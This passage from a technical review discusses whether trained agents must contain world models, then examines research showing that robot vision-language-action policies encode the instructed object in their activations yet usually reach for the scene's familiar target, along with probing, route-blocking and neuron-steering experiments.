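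### From choices to activations

Richens and colleagues state that the theorem shows a model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". A lookup table, for example, can encode a model without using it to plan. For the slippery step, it could store ten answers, "anticlockwise" for k = 0 to 6 and "clockwise" for k = 7 to 9. A researcher can obtain 0.7 by counting seven "anticlockwise" answers out of ten, but the table neither stores that number nor computes any future state.

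A network is unlikely to store 1,280 separate answers for the ring if a few shared estimates would produce them all, and training may well favour the estimates. This argument about learning is plausible, but it is not part of the proof. Richens and colleagues' remark that the activations of a capable agent must encode the model also needs qualifying. Recovering 0.7 takes several queries with different goals, and the network processes each one separately. The information must be in the weights, but the theorem does not require the activations from any single query to contain it, so a probe could fail on an agent that satisfies every assumption.

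Conversely, an agent may have an accurate model but plan badly with it. Its choices then violate the regret bound, and the extraction may fail where a probe would succeed.

Richens and colleagues also criticise the practice of showing that an agent has a world model by editing the model and checking that behaviour changes to match. They argue that this risks circular reasoning, because an agent that responds sensibly to such edits must already have a causal model. The objection would be sound if researchers assumed the response, but in the Sokoban experiments they measured it, and some of the edits failed. Those experiments also address a different question, which is whether a represented route determines the next move.

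The theorem assumes that the environment never changes, so it also can't be used to distinguish a planner from a lookup table by moving the ring's wall. For changing environments, Richens and colleagues cite an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it adapts to enough changes in it.

### Decision transformers and narrow training

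The agents in the earlier sections meet few of the theorem's conditions:

| Condition | Decision transformer | Goal-conditioned policy trained on narrow data |
|---|---|---|
| The target can express sequences and alternatives | No, it is a single number | Usually not, it is a single state |
| Low regret on all such targets | No, control over returns is often coarse | At best on goals like those in the data |
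| Every state is reachable from every other | Not where a collision ends the episode | Depends on the task |
| The agent sees the full state | Not in MemoryDT's task | Often |

The second condition can fail badly, as in Bloom's one-layer model, which overshot low positive target returns. Its regret on the goal "a return of exactly 0.3" was therefore presumably close to 1. An ideal decision transformer would do better, but from its choices we could infer how likely each return is after each action, which does not determine where the action leads. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) starts from a policy that is optimal for just one reward function. This is closer to the usual decision transformer, which also trains on a single reward function but imitates its data and so need not be optimal.

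A network trained by imitation could keep its regret on these bets within the limit that Cifuentes requires, but ordinary training data don't include the bets. Suppose that a network learned from episodes labelled with the bets they had won, and that the recorded agent had chosen each side equally often. At k = 7, an ideal network would choose "at most 7" with probability 0.62, whereas an optimal agent would always choose it. The network's regret on bets of this kind would never exceed about 0.17, which is well within the limit. Its choices would also be more informative than an optimal agent's, because 0.62 is the probability of at most seven successes.

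The extraction also needs a goal input that the researcher can vary. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents without one. These agents have to infer their situation from their history, so any model of the environment must be in their memory. Richens and colleagues write their goals in a formal language called temporal logic, so the best candidates for the original theorem are policies trained to follow instructions in that language. They propose extracting models from such policies as future work.

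## Robot policies that encode the instructed object without obeying it

A vision-language-action model receives its target as a written instruction, such as "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested whether the instruction determines which object the robot picks up. They could read the named object from the models' activations almost perfectly, yet the robots usually reached for a different one.

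### Changing only the named object

Most of the analysis concerns two policies. Pi0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, joins a vision-language model to an "action expert", a second network that turns random noise into a short sequence of movements. GR00T N1.7, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April, has a similar two-part structure and 3 billion parameters. NVIDIA trained it on about 32,000 hours of real data and 8,000 hours of simulated data. Jiang and colleagues compared each model's activations before and after fine-tuning on the test tasks, and measured the behaviour of the fine-tuned versions.

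The simulated tests came from LIBERO, a benchmark of tabletop tasks. Its Object suite has ten scenes, and training pairs each scene with one object that belongs in the basket. The researchers kept the scene and the robot's starting position fixed but named one of five other visible objects. Each of these was the target in some other training scene, so the robot had practised picking it up. They also built six real scenes with six objects each. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot clearly went for each object:

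| Setting | Policy | Named object | Scene's original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pi0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| Real robot | Pi0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 |

FastWAM and LingBot-VA also learn to predict future camera images, but this did not help them follow the instruction. All of these policies went for the named object less than 17 percent of the time, the rate expected from choosing among six objects at random.

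The policies did respond to language. When a random sentence replaced the whole instruction, Pi0.5's success rate on the original task fell from 98.2 to 64.9 percent on the Object suite. On the Goal suite, where several tasks share one scene, it fell from 98.0 to 11.7 percent.

### The target in the activations

Jiang and colleagues averaged the activations at the instruction tokens and trained linear probes to predict the named object and the scene. Both probes were close to perfect in both models, before and after fine-tuning. The object result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the object's name is one of the averaged tokens, so a probe would probably succeed even on a network with random weights. The scene result is more informative, since attention must have carried that information from the image to the instruction tokens.

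Fine-tuning also changed how the activations were organised. The researchers decomposed them into 12 components and measured how much of each component's variance could be explained only by the scene and how much only by the named object. From the second layer onward, fine-tuning raised the scene's share and lowered the object's share in every component, although the object could still be read from the activations.

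*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found a similar gap between what probes can decode and how policies behave. Probes identified the type of prompt with over 99 percent accuracy in policies that mostly behaved the same whatever the prompt. One policy did a task in 29 of 30 attempts when it was told not to.

Jiang and colleagues changed only the instruction. They did not edit the activations or test a remedy, and they state that their analyses do not establish a causal mechanism.

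### Why ignoring the instruction can cost nothing

They suspect the training data, in which a scene often comes with a single task. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this idea as a bound:

I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

The left side is how much the instruction helps predict the action once the scene is known. The right side is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction given the scene, which is zero if every scene has only one instruction. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *APT* (2026) show that, in training, the loss of the best policy that sees only the scene is higher than the loss of the best policy that also reads the instruction by at most the right side.

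A small example with three places on a table shows what training leaves open:

| | Left | Centre | Right | Instruction | Correct movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training scene 1 | soup | milk | butter | Pick up the soup | Left |
| Training scene 2 | butter | soup | milk | Pick up the milk | Right |
| Test in scene 1 | soup | milk | butter | Pick up the milk | Centre |

Three different policies would fit both training scenes perfectly but act differently in the test. A policy that recognises the scene and ignores the instruction goes left. One that remembers where the milk stood in training goes right. Only a policy that finds the named object in the image goes to the centre, and training gives it no advantage over the other two.

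Adding a few counterexamples creates only a weak incentive to follow the instruction. If the milk were the instructed object in 1 percent of the episodes in scene 1, ignoring the instruction there would raise the average loss by 0.056. If it were the instructed object in half of them, the increase would be 0.69.

Lian and colleagues tested the argument by training a policy on LIBERO without instructions. The table gives success rates in percent:

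| Suite | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

The policy needed the instruction only in the Goal suite, where it scored 9.8 percent. A robot that always did the same one of the ten tasks would score about the same. This is good evidence that high scores on the other suites are a poor measure of obedience.

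However, Lian and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that such data prevent a model from learning to depend on the instruction. The policies in the example have the same loss, so which one a model learns depends on its network and earlier training. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, fine-tuned several models on the same two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. Pi0, the predecessor of Pi0.5, did the task that matched the angle 99 percent of the time. A smaller model, SmolVLA, never did the task that matched the angle, but it completed the instructed task only 10 percent of the time.

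Their remedy trains a classifier to identify the task from the image features, while the vision part of the network is trained to make the classifier fail. This makes the image a less stable cue to the task during training. Pi0's rate of following the camera angle fell from 99 percent to 0, and its success at the instructed task rose from 0 to 48 percent. The method was less reliable on Pi0.5, failing in one of three training runs. Probes fitted afterwards could still read the task from the image features, so the policies still encoded the cue but no longer acted on it.

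Jiang and colleagues also point to the small contribution that instruction tokens make to the action expert's input, about 26 to 28 percent for Pi0.5 on LIBERO. But increasing the influence of language does not always make a policy follow the instruction. When Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention to the image, language accounted for over 90 percent of their measure of influence on the action representation, yet Pi0 still followed the camera angle 68 percent of the time.

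### Finding the object but reaching for its old place

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined where six policies first closed the gripper after a change of instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly went to the location of the scene's usual target. Pi0, Pi0-FAST and Pi0.5 mostly went to where the newly named object had been in training. Pi0.5 did this in 157 of 200 episodes and closed the gripper on the named object in only 2.

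This partly conflicts with the finding that Pi0.5 usually keeps to the scene's original object. In LIBERO-Object, the target is always at one of two positions, so an object's memorized position is sometimes also the original target's position. The two experiments also used different combinations of scene and instruction. Both factors may explain some of the conflict, but neither paper resolves it.

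Zhang and colleagues then tested whether Pi0.5 uses the location of the named object at all. They kept the instruction and exchanged the named object with another one. In this network the instruction can reach the action expert by two routes. Image tokens can read the instruction and pass on the location of the object, or the action expert can read the instruction directly. The researchers blocked attention along each route and counted how often the robot reached for the moved object:

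| Route blocked | Reaches in 200 episodes |
|---|---|
| Neither | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |
| Both | 4 |

The located object therefore influences the movement, but the direct route often overrides it by pulling the arm towards the old place. In the original scenes, 199 of 200 reaches were still correct with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so testing only on familiar scenes would not have revealed the conflict. Pi0 also returned to the old place, but blocking either route produced no reaches that counted as finding the moved object. Its attention did not follow the object either, so the behaviour seems to have different causes in the two models.

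The remedy adjusts each route separately. At every step in which the action expert refines a movement, the program computes the predicted change v and recomputes it with each route blocked. It then uses

v + 5 × (effect of the image route) − (effect of the direct route)

On the Object suite with moved targets, this raised the share of correct reaches from 22.0 to 52.6 percent and task success from 16.6 to 40.8 percent. Success on the original tasks fell from 96.7 to 95.2 percent. An earlier method, from *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), amplifies the effect of the whole instruction. It left success with moved targets almost unchanged at 16.4 percent, presumably because it strengthens both routes.

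### Equal probe scores, unequal success

Information can also be readable but in a form that the rest of the system uses badly. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, from August 2026, studies networks that predict the vector a sequence of actions will lead to. A planner then picks the sequence whose predicted vector is closest to the goal's vector.

Suppose one plan ends 2 units from the goal along x and another ends 1 unit away along y, so the second plan is better. If the network multiplies y by 10, a linear probe can still recover both coordinates, but the distances become 2 and 10, and the planner picks the first plan.

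This may be why the four object-pushing models described earlier had nearly equal probe scores but success rates 43 percentage points apart. To explain the gap, the study ranked 64 random plans by each model's distance and by their real outcome. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.28 for the weakest model. Training a model to infer the action between two states raised the correlation to 0.42 and the success rate from 49.3 to 64.0 percent. The most successful model, at 92.7 percent, had a correlation of 0.41, so the ranking of random plans does not explain its additional success.

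These models had trained for only one pass through the data, with one run per version. After ten passes the best method reached 98.7 percent, compared with a published 96 percent for the baseline, so longer training may remove much of the gap.

### Internal concepts that change movement

Some internal features of robot policies do affect movement. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) converted these vectors into word scores, selected groups of neurons that favoured words such as "slow" or "up", and set each group's activations to a constant.

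In simulation with the OpenVLA policy, the "fast" neuron groups produced movements 28 percent larger on average than those from the "slow" groups. Changing the "up" neurons in only the late layers had nearly the full effect, while changing them in only the early layers had almost none.

On a real arm controlled by Pi0-FAST, changing the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths. Changing the "slow" neurons produced the smallest predicted movements, although the robot carried out only the unedited actions in that test. Changing the "high", "fast" or random neurons had little effect. Adding the corresponding word to the prompt worked less well than changing the neurons.

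These edits changed how the robot moved, not which object it chose. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Swann and colleagues that bears more directly on the choice of target. Swann and colleagues copied image-token activations from one Pi0.5 run into another with a different instruction, which could redirect the arm to the first run's target. So the network can act on target information in those tokens, which is consistent with the results of blocking the routes.

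### What carries over to decision transformers

The argument about training loss does not depend on the size of the network or the form of the target. In a decision transformer, the return corresponds to the instruction and the history to the scene, so the bound supports the earlier explanation of why the model trained on hopper-medium hardly used its return tokens.

The gridworld models' targets were more useful for predicting actions than the robot policies' instructions were. In the one-layer model's data, the same view could lead to different actions in episodes with different returns. MemoryDT's task combined both instructions with both layouts, so a network that ignored the instruction could not have predicted the successful turns better than chance. The fact that the gridworld models respond to their targets is therefore consistent with the robot policies' failures.

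The failure rates of robot policies do not apply to small decision transformers. Robot policies start from networks trained on images and text, and models trained on the same demonstrations can differ greatly in how often they follow a visual cue. A small decision transformer has no such pretraining and usually receives a single number as its target. It also has no vocabulary for labeling its neurons, so researchers would have to find directions to edit another way.

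The route-blocking method would transfer more easily. Researchers could stop the current state token from attending to the return tokens, and separately stop earlier state and action tokens from attending to them. The test would need episodes in which the commanded return and the history lead to different actions, because in familiar episodes both routes may lead to the same one.
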